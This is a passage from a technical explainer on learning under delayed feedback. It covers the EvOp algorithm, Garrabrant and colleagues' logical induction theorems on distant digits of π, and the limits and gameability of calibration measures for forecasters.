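where ρ measures how sharply the loss function curves and ε is any fixed number between 0 and 1. A low score is good. The last term is a small allowance in favour of the forecaster under examination, so a rival that takes longer to prove itself must win by more.

For squared error, ρ is 2, so with ε = 0.5 and m = 3 the allowance is 0.056. When EvOp scores the 50% forecaster against the gambler on heads, each coin that lands heads changes the forecaster's score by 0.25 − 0.056, and each that lands tails changes it by −0.75 − 0.056. The average change is about −0.31 per coin. When EvOp scores the gambler instead, the average change is +0.19 per coin, so the gambler's score grows without limit.

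EvOp then finds the worst case for each forecaster, which is the largest value of

i − j − m + (relative score of fᵢ against fⱼ at precision m)

over all rivals j and all m. It copies the prediction of the forecaster with the lowest worst case among those that don't abstain. The terms i, j and m penalize forecasters late in the list, rivals late in the list and comparisons that count very small disagreements. They also make the search finite. Rivals and precisions with a large j + m can't produce the maximum, and forecasters with a large enough i can't produce the minimum.

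### What EvOp converges to

A forecaster is Bayes-optimal if each of its predictions has the lowest possible expected loss given the observations so far, and every outcome it predicts is eventually revealed with probability 1. By Theorem 1, if F contains a forecaster that is Bayes-optimal on some subsequence, the difference between its loss and EvOp's loss on individual predictions in that subsequence goes to zero, not just the average difference. The 50% forecaster is Bayes-optimal in the coin example, so EvOp's predictions there converge to 50%, even though its average regret can't go to zero.

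The proof first shows that an optimal forecaster's worst-case score stays bounded with probability 1. Suppose an optimal forecaster predicts y and a rival predicts y + d. With squared error, the optimal forecaster's loss minus the rival's is

2(x − y)d − d²,

where x is the outcome. The first term is luck, and its expected value is zero because y is the mean of x given the observations. The second always favours the optimal forecaster. On an independent subsequence, each outcome is known before the next comparison starts, so the luck terms behave like successive fair bets. The probability that such bets ever give the rival a lead of Λ shrinks exponentially in Λ, and the penalties for j and m keep the total probability small over infinitely many rivals.

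If a forecaster differs from the optimal one by at least some fixed amount infinitely often, the second term grows faster than the allowance, and the score goes to infinity. Only finitely many forecasters can keep a worst-case score below the optimal forecaster's bound. Those that remain in use all converge to the same predictions, so EvOp does too.

The proof has some gaps. In bounding a rival's lead, it replaces a factor that depends on m with its value at m = 1, which makes the bound too small. The missing factor grows only like m², so the exponential penalty for m still outweighs it. A reviewer in the Open Philanthropy collection found other gaps in an earlier version, including that it treated the random length of the test sequence as fixed. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired and suggested using standard results about fair bets.

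The assumption of a Bayes-optimal forecaster is strong. An internal reviewer at Open Philanthropy objected that it amounts to assuming a predictor that does well on short computations also does well on long ones, which is the main thing one would want to establish. If F contains a very good forecaster but no optimal one, the theorem gives no guarantee, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how to converge on the best forecaster available.

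### How long it takes

Theorem 2 gives a time bound when F is finite and every forecaster always makes a prediction. Let g(n) be a day by which outcome n is known, and h(n) a day by which any rival will have disagreed with the optimal forecaster at least once after day n. Starting from day 1 and repeatedly applying g and then h gives a day from which the learner copies the optimal forecaster, except with probability p. The number of repetitions grows like log(1/p).

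If g(n) is 10n, each repetition multiplies the waiting time by about ten. If g grows faster, the waiting time increases much more quickly. In the earlier example of questions that take 2^k steps, the answer to question k arrives around day 2^(k/2). An independent subsequence that starts with question 5 can continue with questions 6, 8, 16 and 256. The answer to question 256 arrives on day 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. About forty answers have arrived by day 2^20, but this subsequence uses only four of them. EvOp therefore ignores most of the evidence as a safeguard against dependence between outcomes, even in environments where there is none.

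If some of the computations never halt, g is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. According to the paper, "to call these bounds 'weak' is an understatement".

### Delays that keep regret low

Other researchers have found conditions on the delays under which ordinary regret stays low. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, run several copies of a learning method designed for prompt feedback. For each prediction they use a copy that isn't waiting for an answer, or start a new one if all are waiting, so each copy works on an independent subsequence. EvOp keeps one such subsequence for each comparison, whereas this method divides all the predictions among the copies and discards none.

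The number of copies, M, is one more than the largest number of answers outstanding at any time. If one copy with prompt feedback has regret of at most c√n over n predictions, the M copies together have at most c√(Mn), so the average regret is at most c√(M/n). With a million predictions and never more than 99 answers outstanding, this bound is 0.01c, compared with 0.001c for prompt feedback. The average regret goes to zero as long as the share of predictions with outstanding answers shrinks to zero, even if the delays have no upper limit. Garrabrant and colleagues described this work as limited to bounded delays, but a reviewer corrected that description.

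Random delays satisfy the condition if they are independent, have the same distribution and have a finite average. For an average delay of 100 steps and a million predictions, Joulani and colleagues bound the expected maximum number of outstanding answers at about 203. The coins violate the condition because nine tenths of the answers are outstanding at the end of each run.

The number of outstanding answers is a better measure than the longest delay. In an example from *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2020), a single lost answer makes the longest delay as long as the whole experiment, even though only one answer is outstanding. The paper's method for a single learner adapts to the delays without assuming any limit on them.

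Many later results use the total delay D, the sum of the waiting times up to step T. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) obtains regret of order √T + √D for convex losses, whatever the sequence of outcomes. Average regret therefore vanishes if D grows more slowly than T². In the coin example, D is about 0.4T² at the end of a run, so the bound is proportional to T and doesn't guarantee that average regret vanishes.

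Curved losses such as squared error allow lower regret when few answers are missing. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives a regret bound that grows like the longest delay times log T for a broad class of such losses. Qiu, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback*, replace the longest delay in the bound with the largest number of answers missing at any one time. Their algorithm doesn't require the kind of loss to be specified in advance.

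A learner doesn't always need to track every pending answer. *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* (2025) limits how many past predictions the learner can follow at once. If every delay is d steps and the learner eventually sees how all its options would have done, it can reach the best possible rate, of order √(T(d + 1) log K) for K options, while following only a constant number of predictions. Sparse scoring therefore loses little when delays are fixed, but it loses more in EvOp because the gaps between scored predictions keep growing.

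Long computations rarely satisfy the conditions for low regret. Even in the earlier variant where question k takes only k³ steps, a predictor that carries over every unused step can answer at most about 34,000 of the first million questions by day 1,000,000, and the share keeps falling. The share of answers still outstanding tends to zero only if the predictor has enough steps to answer nearly every question soon after its day.

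When answers arrive more slowly, one can change the measure of success instead. *No Weighted-Regret Learning in Adversarial Bandits with Delays* (Bistritz, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that delays of order t log t at step t can force every algorithm's regret to grow in proportion to T, but that two standard algorithms still achieve vanishing regret when the steps are suitably weighted. The delays in the coin example are within this range, since each run lasts about nine times as long as everything before it. With runs of 10^(10^k) outcomes, the delays are of order t^10, which is far outside the range.

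Assumptions about the outcomes can also replace conditions on the delays. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, improves one fixed objective using many noisy measurements. According to *Distributed stochastic optimization with large delays*, it still converges when the delays grow without limit at a polynomial rate, if the step sizes are chosen carefully. A late measurement remains useful because the objective hasn't changed. Late answers about a frequency also remain useful if they are independent draws from one source.

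### From random outcomes to fixed ones

The outcomes of computations are fixed, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply to them directly. But the two facts in its proof, about the scores of optimal and non-optimal forecasters, hold for random sequences with probability 1. Martin-Löf's definition counts a fixed sequence as random if it has every probability-1 property that an algorithm can check. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that if F contains all Turing machines, EvOp also converges on sequences that are random in this sense. One example is the binary expansion of Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. Convergence on this sequence is of little practical use, because no computable forecaster can beat a constant forecast of 50% on its digits.

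A useful version would cover computable sequences and efficient forecasters, such as those that run in polynomial time. The authors didn't know of a satisfactory definition of randomness for this case. They suggest calling a sequence random relative to a class F of forecasters if it has every property that a member of F can check and that random sequences have with probability 1. If a forecaster in F kept outperforming the optimal one, it would reveal that the sequence lacks such a property, contradicting its randomness. They consider this a strong reason to expect EvOp to work on such sequences, but it is not a proof.

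If the digits of π at positions 10^n are random in a sense of this kind, and F contains a program that always forecasts a 10% chance of a 7, EvOp's forecasts would converge to 10%. But EvOp does not relate its predictions about different statements to one another, so its probabilities for "this digit is a 7" and "this digit is not a 7" may not add up to 1.

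## Distant digits of π: the logical induction theorem

A logical inductor assigns a price to every sentence of a formal language on every day. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a sequence of decidable claims is pseudorandom with frequency p, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches p, however long the claim takes to settle. The proof relies only on the logical induction criterion, which roughly means that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from the prices while risking a limited amount. It doesn't assume random outcomes or an optimal forecaster, as the proof for EvOp does.

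### Prices, traders and net worth

A market is a computable sequence of daily price lists, each giving every sentence a price from $0 to $1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of 10%. Traders can buy or sell any number of shares at the listed price. A trader who sells a share without owning one receives the price now and owes $1 if the sentence turns out to be true.

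Answers come from the deductive process, the growing list of proved sentences. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy for each day. For each sentence it trades, the strategy has a formula that calculates how many shares to buy or sell from the prices up to and including that day's. The formulas can use rational numbers, addition, multiplication, maximums and a restricted form of division. This makes them continuous, so a small change in price never causes a sudden jump in the number of shares traded, which matters for sentences about their own prices.

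One strategy is to compare the price of a sentence with that of its double negation. If the sentence is 5 cents cheaper, the trader buys 0.05 shares of it and sells 0.05 shares of the double negation. Both kinds of share are worth the same in the end, so the trader profits from the price gap without knowing whether the sentence is true.

A trader is efficient if it writes down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. It doesn't have to compute the prices that appear in its formulas, because the market supplies them.

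To value shares in unsettled claims, Garrabrant and colleagues consider possible worlds, each of which assigns true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it agrees with every sentence on that day's list and obeys the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world may still be mathematically impossible. For example, the same digit of π can be both a 7 and a 3 until the list rules that out. A trader's plausible net worth is the range of values its cash and shares have in the plausible worlds. If its only trade was to buy one share in an unsettled claim for 6 cents, its net worth is −6 cents in some plausible worlds and 94 cents in others.

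A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the sentence joins the list on day 10, the trader's net worth never falls below −$4.50, and from day 10 on it rises by 50 cents a day in every plausible world.

A trader can also gain from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose a theory proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

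A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it. Such a trader can still make money, but its gains can't grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm pools the traders' orders each day and finds prices at which the pool gains almost nothing.

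The price of any single sentence therefore converges. If it kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, gaining 20 cents per cycle with at most 40 cents at risk. But the trader must keep its purchases small. If it bought 10 shares in the first cycle, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third, it would still profit in every cycle, but in a plausible world where the sentence is false, its net worth after each purchase would be −$4, −$38 and −$378. With no lower limit on its net worth, the trader would not be exploiting the market.

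### Digits at Ackermann positions

The example for learning frequencies is the sequence of claims "digit number Ack(n, n) of π is a 7". Ack is the Ackermann function, which eventually overtakes every function that a program can compute using only loops whose length is fixed before the loop starts, including 2^n and a tower of n twos. In its most common version, Ack(1, 1) is 3, Ack(2, 2) is 7, Ack(3, 3) is 61 and Ack(4, 4) is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3. Counting from the decimal point, digits 3, 7 and 61 of π are 1, 6 and 5, so the first three claims are false. Nobody can settle the fourth by computing the digit, because the number giving its position has far more digits than the observable universe has atoms.

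Each claim is still decidable. The sequence of claims is efficiently computable because each claim specifies the position using the definition of Ack and the number n, rather than writing out the position.

Preemptive learning, another theorem about logical inductors, implies that if each of these claims will cost about 10 cents at some later time, then for large n the nth claim already costs about 10 cents on day n. But the theorem doesn't establish that the price ever reaches 10 cents, and proving that requires an assumption about the digits.

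### Selecting claims by price

The assumption is that no rule of a certain kind can select a subsequence in which the frequency of 7s differs from one tenth. The rules are weightings, which resemble von Mises's place selections. A weighting is a sequence of numbers w₁, w₂, w₃, … between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 selects a claim, 0 leaves it out, and a fraction counts it in part.

A weighting is divergent if its numbers sum to infinity. Selecting every second claim gives a divergent weighting. The weights 1/n are also divergent, though their sum takes 12,367 terms to reach 10. The weights 1/n² are not divergent, because their sum never exceeds 1.65.

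A weighting is generable from the prices if an efficient program can write, for each n, a formula of the kind traders use that gives wₙ from the prices up to day n. For example, the weight can be 0 when the nth claim costs 50 cents or less on day n, 1 when it costs 51 cents or more, and rise linearly in between. This weighting selects the claims that are more likely than not according to the market's prices. Any weighting that a program can compute in polynomial time is also generable, since the formula can be the number wₙ itself.

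Let tᵢ be 1 if claim i is true and 0 if it is false. A sequence of decidable claims is pseudorandom with frequency p over the generable divergent weightings if, for every one of them, the weighted fraction of true claims

(w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

approaches p as n grows.

In Church's definition of randomness, a selection rule can read every earlier term of the sequence. Here, a rule must either compute the earlier answers in the time available or infer them from the prices, which eventually approach $0 or $1 for settled claims. The definition here also doesn't specify how fast the fraction must converge, unlike the definition of an irreducible pattern in the generalized Benford test.

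Suppose an efficiently computable sequence of decidable claims is pseudorandom with frequency p over the divergent weightings generable from a logical inductor's prices. Then the inductor's price for the nth claim on day n converges to p (Theorem 4.4.2). If the claims that the nth Ackermann digit of π is a 7 meet this condition with p = 1/10, their prices on day n approach 10 cents.

The theorem is about a different claim each day, whereas the price of any one claim eventually approaches $0 or $1. It also covers claims somewhat further ahead. Claims 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on also form a pseudorandom sequence, because any rule for selecting among them is also a rule for selecting among all the claims. The price of claim n² on day n therefore approaches 10 cents as well.

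### The trader in the proof

The proof is by contradiction. If the prices didn't converge to p, one could construct an efficient trader that exploits them. For example, if p is 10%, the nth claim might cost less than 6 cents on day n for infinitely many n. In Garrabrant and colleagues' construction, the trader's basic rule is to buy one share at 6 cents or less, nothing at 8 cents or more, and an amount that falls linearly in between, such as half a share at 7 cents.

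The trader makes money if a tenth of the claims it buys are true. At 6 cents each, 1,000 shares cost $60 and pay about $100 once they have all settled.

This calculation needs more than the overall frequency of 7s, because the trader buys only the cheap claims. If the price were low exactly when the digit was not a 7, every share the trader bought would be worthless, even though a tenth of all the claims are true. Pseudorandomness rules this out, but only because its definition includes weightings that depend on prices. The trader buys between 0 and 1 shares each day, and an efficiently written formula determines the amount from the prices, so its purchases are themselves a generable weighting. As long as they sum to infinity, the fraction of purchased shares that pay out must approach 10%.

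The trader must also limit its unsettled holdings. Suppose it bought one share every day at 6 cents, and the answers arrived as slowly as in the earlier example, where question k takes 2^k steps and the budget on day n is n² steps. By day 1,048,576, when the budget is 2^40 steps, it would have spent about $62,900 and received only about forty answers. In a plausible world where all the unsettled claims are false, it would have lost nearly all of that money, and its losses would grow without limit. It therefore would not exploit the market, even if a tenth of its shares eventually paid.

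The trader in the proof therefore never holds more than one unsettled share in total. Each day it multiplies the order from its basic rule by 1 minus its unsettled holdings. In the following example, it learns on day 5 that the claim from day 2 is false, and on day 6 that the claim from day 3 is true.

| Day | Price of the day's claim | Order under the basic rule | Unsettled shares already held | Shares bought |
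|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 cents | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 cents | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 cents | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5 cents | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 cents | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 7 cents | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

By day 6 it has spent 11.25 cents and received 50 cents from the half share that paid. The purchase it missed on day 4 makes no difference in the long run, because cheap claims keep appearing.

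An efficient trader may not have time to work out whether the deductive process has settled a claim, since this can require checking a huge number of combinations of truth values. On day n, it therefore runs the check on each of the lists for days 1 to n, with a limit of n steps per list, and treats the claim as settled only if one of the checks finishes and finds it settled. The trader never mistakes an unsettled claim for a settled one, and it eventually recognizes every decidable claim as settled, though possibly later than the deductive process settles it.

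Even with this limit, the purchases sum to infinity. Suppose their total were finite. After some day m, the trader would then buy less than half a share altogether. Eventually it would recognize every claim bought up to day m as settled, leaving more than half of its limit free. But the price falls below 6 cents infinitely often, so on some later day the trader would buy more than half a share, which is a contradiction. (The paper prints "bounded" at this step where the argument requires "unbounded".)

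The last step is to calculate the trader's net worth. Let A be the number of shares it has bought. Each cost at most 8 cents, so it has spent at most 0.08A dollars. By pseudorandomness, once n is large enough, at least 9% of the shares are in true claims. A plausible world can count a true claim as false only while the claim is unsettled, and the unsettled holdings never exceed one share. The net worth in dollars is therefore at least

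0.09A − 1 − 0.08A = 0.01A − 1

in every plausible world. For 100,000 shares, this is $999. The guaranteed profit per share is only 1 cent, instead of the 4 cents in the calculation above, because the trader may have bought at close to 8 cents and the frequency may still be slightly below 10%. In general, if the price is below p − ε infinitely often, the net worth is eventually at least εA/4 − 1. Since A grows without limit, so does the net worth. Only finitely many days come before this bound applies, so the earlier losses are limited too. The trader exploits the market, which contradicts the logical induction criterion.

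If the price is above 14 cents infinitely often, the trader sells instead. The limit on unsettled shares matters even more here, because a share bought for 8 cents can lose at most 8 cents, while a share sold for 12 cents loses 88 cents if the claim is true.

For the Ackermann digits, this trader is extremely slow. After buying a full share in the fourth claim, it must wait for the deductive process to settle that digit, and a proof that records the known computation would have at least about Ack(4, 4) characters. It can't buy any claims in the meantime. Like EvOp, it learns from a very sparse subsequence, and the theorem gives no date by which the price will be close to 10 cents. Because of this sparseness, Theorem 4.4.5 requires pseudorandomness only over suitably sparse generable weightings, rather than all of them.

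Undecidable claims could also stop the trader from trading, because a share in a claim that never settles would permanently use up part of the trader's limit. A different theorem, non-dogmatism, covers such claims individually. If the theory neither proves nor refutes a claim, the claim's price converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1. If the price went to zero, a trader could buy one share at less than 50 cents, another at less than 25 cents, and so on, spending at most $1 in total. The claim would remain true in some plausible worlds, where the value of the trader's holdings would grow without bound.

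### What the hypothesis requires

Cryptographers usually consider a sequence unpredictable if no polynomial-time program can predict it. The hypothesis of Theorem 4.4.2 is stronger, because a generable weighting can use the market's prices without computing them. Computing the prices takes more than polynomial time. If it didn't, an efficient trader could compute each day's prices in advance and profit without limit from sentences built to contradict them. So a sequence can be unpredictable to every polynomial-time program and still fail the hypothesis, if the prices contain information about the answers that takes longer to compute. Garrabrant and colleagues informally describe a sequence that meets the hypothesis as one that appears pseudorandom to all reasoners with the same running time as the logical inductor.

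Suppose that on day n the nth claim already costs nearly $1 if it is true and nearly nothing if it is false. The rule that selects claims costing more than 50 cents picks out only true ones, so the theorem's hypothesis fails. This does no harm, because these prices are much better forecasts than the overall frequency.

The theorem concludes more than it assumes, although it may seem circular. It assumes that the prices don't help to separate the true claims from the false ones, and concludes that the prices approach the overall frequency of true claims. Prices can meet that assumption and still be wrong. If a 7 always cost 6 cents, or its price moved at random between 2 and 30 cents, the prices would contain no information about the digits. The theorem shows that a logical inductor's prices can't keep behaving in either way.

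The hypothesis is hard to check because it is a different condition for each logical inductor. It is more plausible when the claims are about very distant digits. If the nth claim were about the digit at position 10^n, a logical inductor that spent 2^(2^n) steps on the prices for day n would have time to compute the digit, and its prices might reflect the answer. The Ackermann positions eventually outgrow 2^(2^n) and even a tower of n twos, so for large n, a logical inductor with a running time of this kind can't compute the nth claim's digit by day n with any known method.

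An undiscovered shortcut might still exist, so for π the hypothesis remains an assumption. Even a proof that π is normal wouldn't establish it. If we change the digits of any normal number to 7 at positions Ack(1, 1), Ack(2, 2), Ack(3, 3) and so on, the new number is still normal, because the changed positions make up a vanishing fraction of all positions, but every claim in the sequence is true of it. A proof for π would have to deal with these sparse positions specifically, and with every generable way of selecting among them.

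A truly random sequence satisfies the hypothesis with probability 1. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of adding new symbols c₁, c₂, c₃, … to the language and tossing a biased coin to decide whether each is true. Each weighting has probability 0 of selecting a different frequency, provided the prices it uses for claim n don't reflect toss n. There are only countably many generable weightings, so the probability that at least one of them does so is also 0. But the theorem doesn't cover this sequence, because it requires axioms that a program can list, and no program can list the results of random tosses.

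Some sequences with fixed answers also satisfy the theorem's hypothesis. Since the market's prices are computable, a slow program can simulate them, work through the list of generable weightings, and choose each answer so that true and false stay nearly balanced under every weighting considered so far. The claims "this program outputs 1 on input n" are then decidable, easy to write down and pseudorandom with frequency 1/2 for that market. This sequence is designed around a particular market, so it is no evidence about π.

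### Sequences that are always true

Under provability induction (Theorem 4.2.1), the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 for every efficiently computable sequence of theorems. If the sentences are refutable instead, the price approaches $0. This requires no assumption about unpredictability. It follows directly from Theorem 4.4.2, because when every claim is true, the weighted fraction of true claims is 1 for every weighting, and the sequence is therefore pseudorandom with frequency 1 over any class of weightings. The trader in the proof then doesn't rely on averages, since a share bought for 94 cents always gains 6 cents.

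Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the theory can't prove this for all inputs at once. It can prove it for each input n separately, from a record of the program's run on n. Even if that proof doesn't arrive until day 2^n, the claim that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2 costs nearly $1 on day n, once n is large enough. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who, after checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results, could begin to trust new ones before he could prove them.

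Provability induction doesn't determine the price of a 7 at the Ackermann positions unless the claims are all true or all false. The related Theorem 4.5.1 applies to these digits without any assumption about randomness. For each n, exactly one of the ten claims "digit number Ack(n, n) is a 0" to "digit number Ack(n, n) is a 9" is true. If shares in all ten claims together cost 90 cents, a trader could buy one of each and be sure of receiving $1 once the deductive process had established that exactly one claim is true. The sum of the ten prices on day n therefore approaches $1, which EvOp doesn't guarantee. The further conclusion that each price approaches 10 cents depends on the unproved assumption about π.

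## Correlated clusters: calibration when the frequency never settles

Theorem 4.4.2 shows that prices approach the frequency of a pseudorandom sequence, but it applies only if that frequency exists. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example, called *clusters*, in which the fraction of true sentences never settles, although 50% is a sensible probability for every sentence late in the sequence. The sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each sentence in block k is equivalent to "digit number Ack(k, k) of π is even", so the sentences in a block are all true or all false. The block sizes match the lengths of the runs of coin tosses in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, but here the answers are fixed mathematical facts.

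The digits at positions 3, 7 and 61 settle the first three blocks:

| Block | Digit | Sentences in block | Sentences so far | True so far | Running frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (odd) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 (even) | 10 | 11 | 10 | 0.909 |
| 3 | 5 (odd) | 100 | 111 | 10 | 0.090 |
| 4 | unknown | 1,000 | 1,111 | 1,010 or 10 | 0.909 or 0.009 |

Block k has 10^(k−1) sentences, and the first k blocks together have (10^k − 1)/9. The latest block therefore makes up 9 × 10^(k−1)/(10^k − 1) of the total, which is just over 0.9 from the second block on. So the running frequency is above 0.9 at the end of a true block and below 0.1 at the end of a false one, regardless of the truth values in earlier blocks.

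The tenth block contains a billion sentences that all depend on one digit. Someone who can't compute that digit should give each of them 50%. At the end of the block, either more than 90% or less than 10% of all the claims they have put at 50% will be true, so they will look badly calibrated. Their calibration looks good only when the frequency of true claims is near 50%. That frequency is exactly 50% on days 2 and 20, and on day 202 if the fourth block is true. In that case, it is between 45% and 55% on only 41 of the fourth block's 1,000 days.

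One could allow for the correlation by checking conditional probabilities, such as the probability of claim 500 given the answers to claims 1 to 499. Garrabrant and colleagues reject this because the unconditional probability is almost always the one of interest. Recovering it would require averaging over every possible combination of earlier answers. Claim 21 already has 2^20 of these combinations, more than a million, and small errors in so many terms would make the average useless.

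### Recurring calibration

Logical inductors do have a calibration property that holds for sequences like this one. It applies to an efficiently computable sequence of decidable claims and a price range from a to b. The nth claim gets a weight of 0 if its price on day n is outside the range, 1 if the price is well inside, and a fraction if it is just inside. If these weights sum to infinity, the recurring calibration theorem (4.3.3) guarantees that the weighted fraction of true claims has a limit point between a and b, so if the fraction converges, its limit is in that range. For example, if claims priced between 79 and 81 cents keep appearing and the weighted fraction of them that are true converges, its limit is between 79% and 81%.

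A limit point of a sequence is a value that the sequence comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … has two limit points and no limit. The theorem therefore guarantees that the fraction of true claims keeps returning to the price range, or arbitrarily close to it. It doesn't limit the time until the next return or set a minimum for how long the fraction stays there. If the blocks had 10^(10^k) sentences instead of 10^(k−1), the market would look badly calibrated on all but a vanishing share of days, and the theorem would still hold.

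Recurring calibration also doesn't determine the right price for *clusters*. As long as even and odd digits both keep turning up, the running frequency crosses every value between 10% and 90% infinitely often, in ever smaller steps, so every value in that range is a limit point. A market that always charged 30 cents would therefore satisfy the theorem's conclusion, and so would one that always charged 50 cents.

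### How to game calibration

Calibration is a weak requirement even when frequencies converge, because a predictor can correct its calibration by misreporting probabilities. Suppose it has given 80% to 100 claims, of which only 70 were true. If it then gives 80% to 50 claims it has already confirmed are true, 120 of the 150 claims are true, which is exactly 80%.

A predictor with accurate probabilities can also improve its calibration by misreporting them. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes outcomes that come in groups of three: a fair coin toss, then a certain 0, then a certain 1. An honest forecaster predicts 50%, 0% and 100%. After 100 groups, the number of 1s among its 50% forecasts is typically about five away from 50. A strategic forecaster also starts each group with 50%. If the toss gives a 1, it predicts 50% again for the certain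 0, and if the toss gives a 0, it predicts 50% for the certain 1. Exactly half of its 50% forecasts are followed by a 1, so it is perfectly calibrated, although it has predicted 50% for 100 outcomes it already knew.

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a randomized procedure can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the outcomes. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, therefore recommend testing expertise with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. In the example with groups of three, the strategic forecaster's Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

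The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of truth among the claims that received it. The refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes within each such group, and it is low when the forecaster has separated likely claims from unlikely ones. A forecaster who always gives 50% on *clusters* has a Brier score of 0.25 every day. On day 20, the calibration score is 0 and the refinement score is 0.25. By day 111, the calibration score has risen to 0.168 and the refinement score has fallen to 0.082, even though the forecasts are the same and the forecaster is no better or worse informed.

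Foster and Hart also show how to correct a poorly calibrated forecast as it goes along, by replacing it with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast. This lowers the Brier score by about the calibration score if each day's weather is known before the next forecast. When answers are delayed, the correction can make the score worse. Applying it to *clusters* after the third block would replace 50% with 9% for a thousand claims that are all as likely to be true as false, raising the expected Brier score on them from 0.25 to about 0.42.

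Another approach is to change the measure of calibration. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that under all earlier measures, a forecaster never scores worse by replacing every forecast with the average of its forecasts. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Under the most common measure, an honest forecaster has an error of at least 1/3, because almost all its forecasts are different, so each is compared with a single outcome. If a forecaster always gives 50%, its error shrinks towards zero.

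Their alternative chooses a threshold at random and divides the forecasts into those below it and those above. It adds up the errors in each group, squares the two totals, and averages over all thresholds. The proof that honest forecasts have the lowest expected score assumes independent outcomes, but the claims within a block of *clusters* are completely dependent. On day 111, the constant 50% forecast again scores 0.168.

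### Recurring unbiasedness

The recurring unbiasedness theorem (4.3.6) limits gaming by testing many more subsequences. Let Pᵢ be the price of claim i on day i, and let tᵢ be its truth value, 1 or 0. For an efficiently computable sequence of decidable claims and any generable divergent weighting, the bias

(w₁(P₁ − t₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ − tₙ)) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

has 0 as a limit point, and if it converges, it converges to 0. Recurring calibration is the special case in which the weighting selects a price range.

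The theorem excludes a market that keeps pricing claims at 80 cents when a fast rule can recognize that they are certain, because the weighting that selects those claims would show a bias of −0.2 forever. It also excludes a constant price of 30 cents on *clusters*, if the digits' parities behave like fair coin tosses. A fast rule can pick out the first claim in each block (claims 1, 2, 12, 112 and so on). Half of these are true in the long run, so the bias on them would approach −0.2.

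The proof starts by supposing that the bias eventually stays below some negative value, such as −0.1, so that the claims are on average worth at least 10 cents more than their prices. For each possible starting day, Garrabrant and colleagues define a trader that spreads the purchase of one share over a very long run of claims. If every weight is 1, the trader that starts on day 99 buys 0.0005 of a share in each day's claim for 2,000 days. Buying at this rate from day 1 to day 2,098 would yield a profit of at least 10.4 cents. The trader missed the first 98 days, but these can account for at most 4.9 cents of that profit, so it makes at least 5 cents once all the claims have settled.

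A single trader of this kind gains very little, but there is one for every late enough starting day. Another trader can run them one after another, limiting how much it has at stake in unsettled claims, and collect at least 5 cents from each. Its profits grow without limit, which the logical induction criterion forbids. The bias therefore can't stay below −0.1, or below any other negative value. The same argument with sales instead of purchases shows that the bias can't stay above any positive value.

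If the bias keeps changing sign, it must also keep passing close to zero, because each new claim changes the average less as the total weight grows. Zero is therefore a limit point of the bias. The argument doesn't rule out large swings, because each trader's profit depends on the bias on the day it stops buying. For example, a trader that buys *clusters* claims at 50 cents and stops at the end of a false block loses money.

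Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that logical inductors are unbiased on every generable subsequence where the frequency of truth converges. The theorem as stated requires the bias to converge, so the average price must converge too. On a subsequence where the frequency keeps oscillating, the theorem rules out little beyond a lasting bias in one direction.

### Unbiasedness from feedback

The bias does converge to zero on subsequences sparse enough for each answer to become available before the next prediction. Theorem 4.3.8 describes these subsequences with a strictly increasing deferral function f, where "deferral" means that f(n) is greater than n and computable in time polynomial in f(n). The bias converges to zero for every generable divergent weighting that gives weight only to days f(1), f(2), f(3), …, if the truth of the claim for day f(n) can be computed in a number of steps at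 most proportional to f(n + 1). The proof still works if the number of steps is polynomial in f(n + 1).

Suppose the nth claim takes 2^n steps to settle. Starting from day 2, the answer takes 4 steps, so day 4 can come next. The answer to claim 4 takes 16 steps, and the answer to claim 16 takes 65,536. The guarantee then covers the days

2, 4, 16, 65,536, 2^65,536, …

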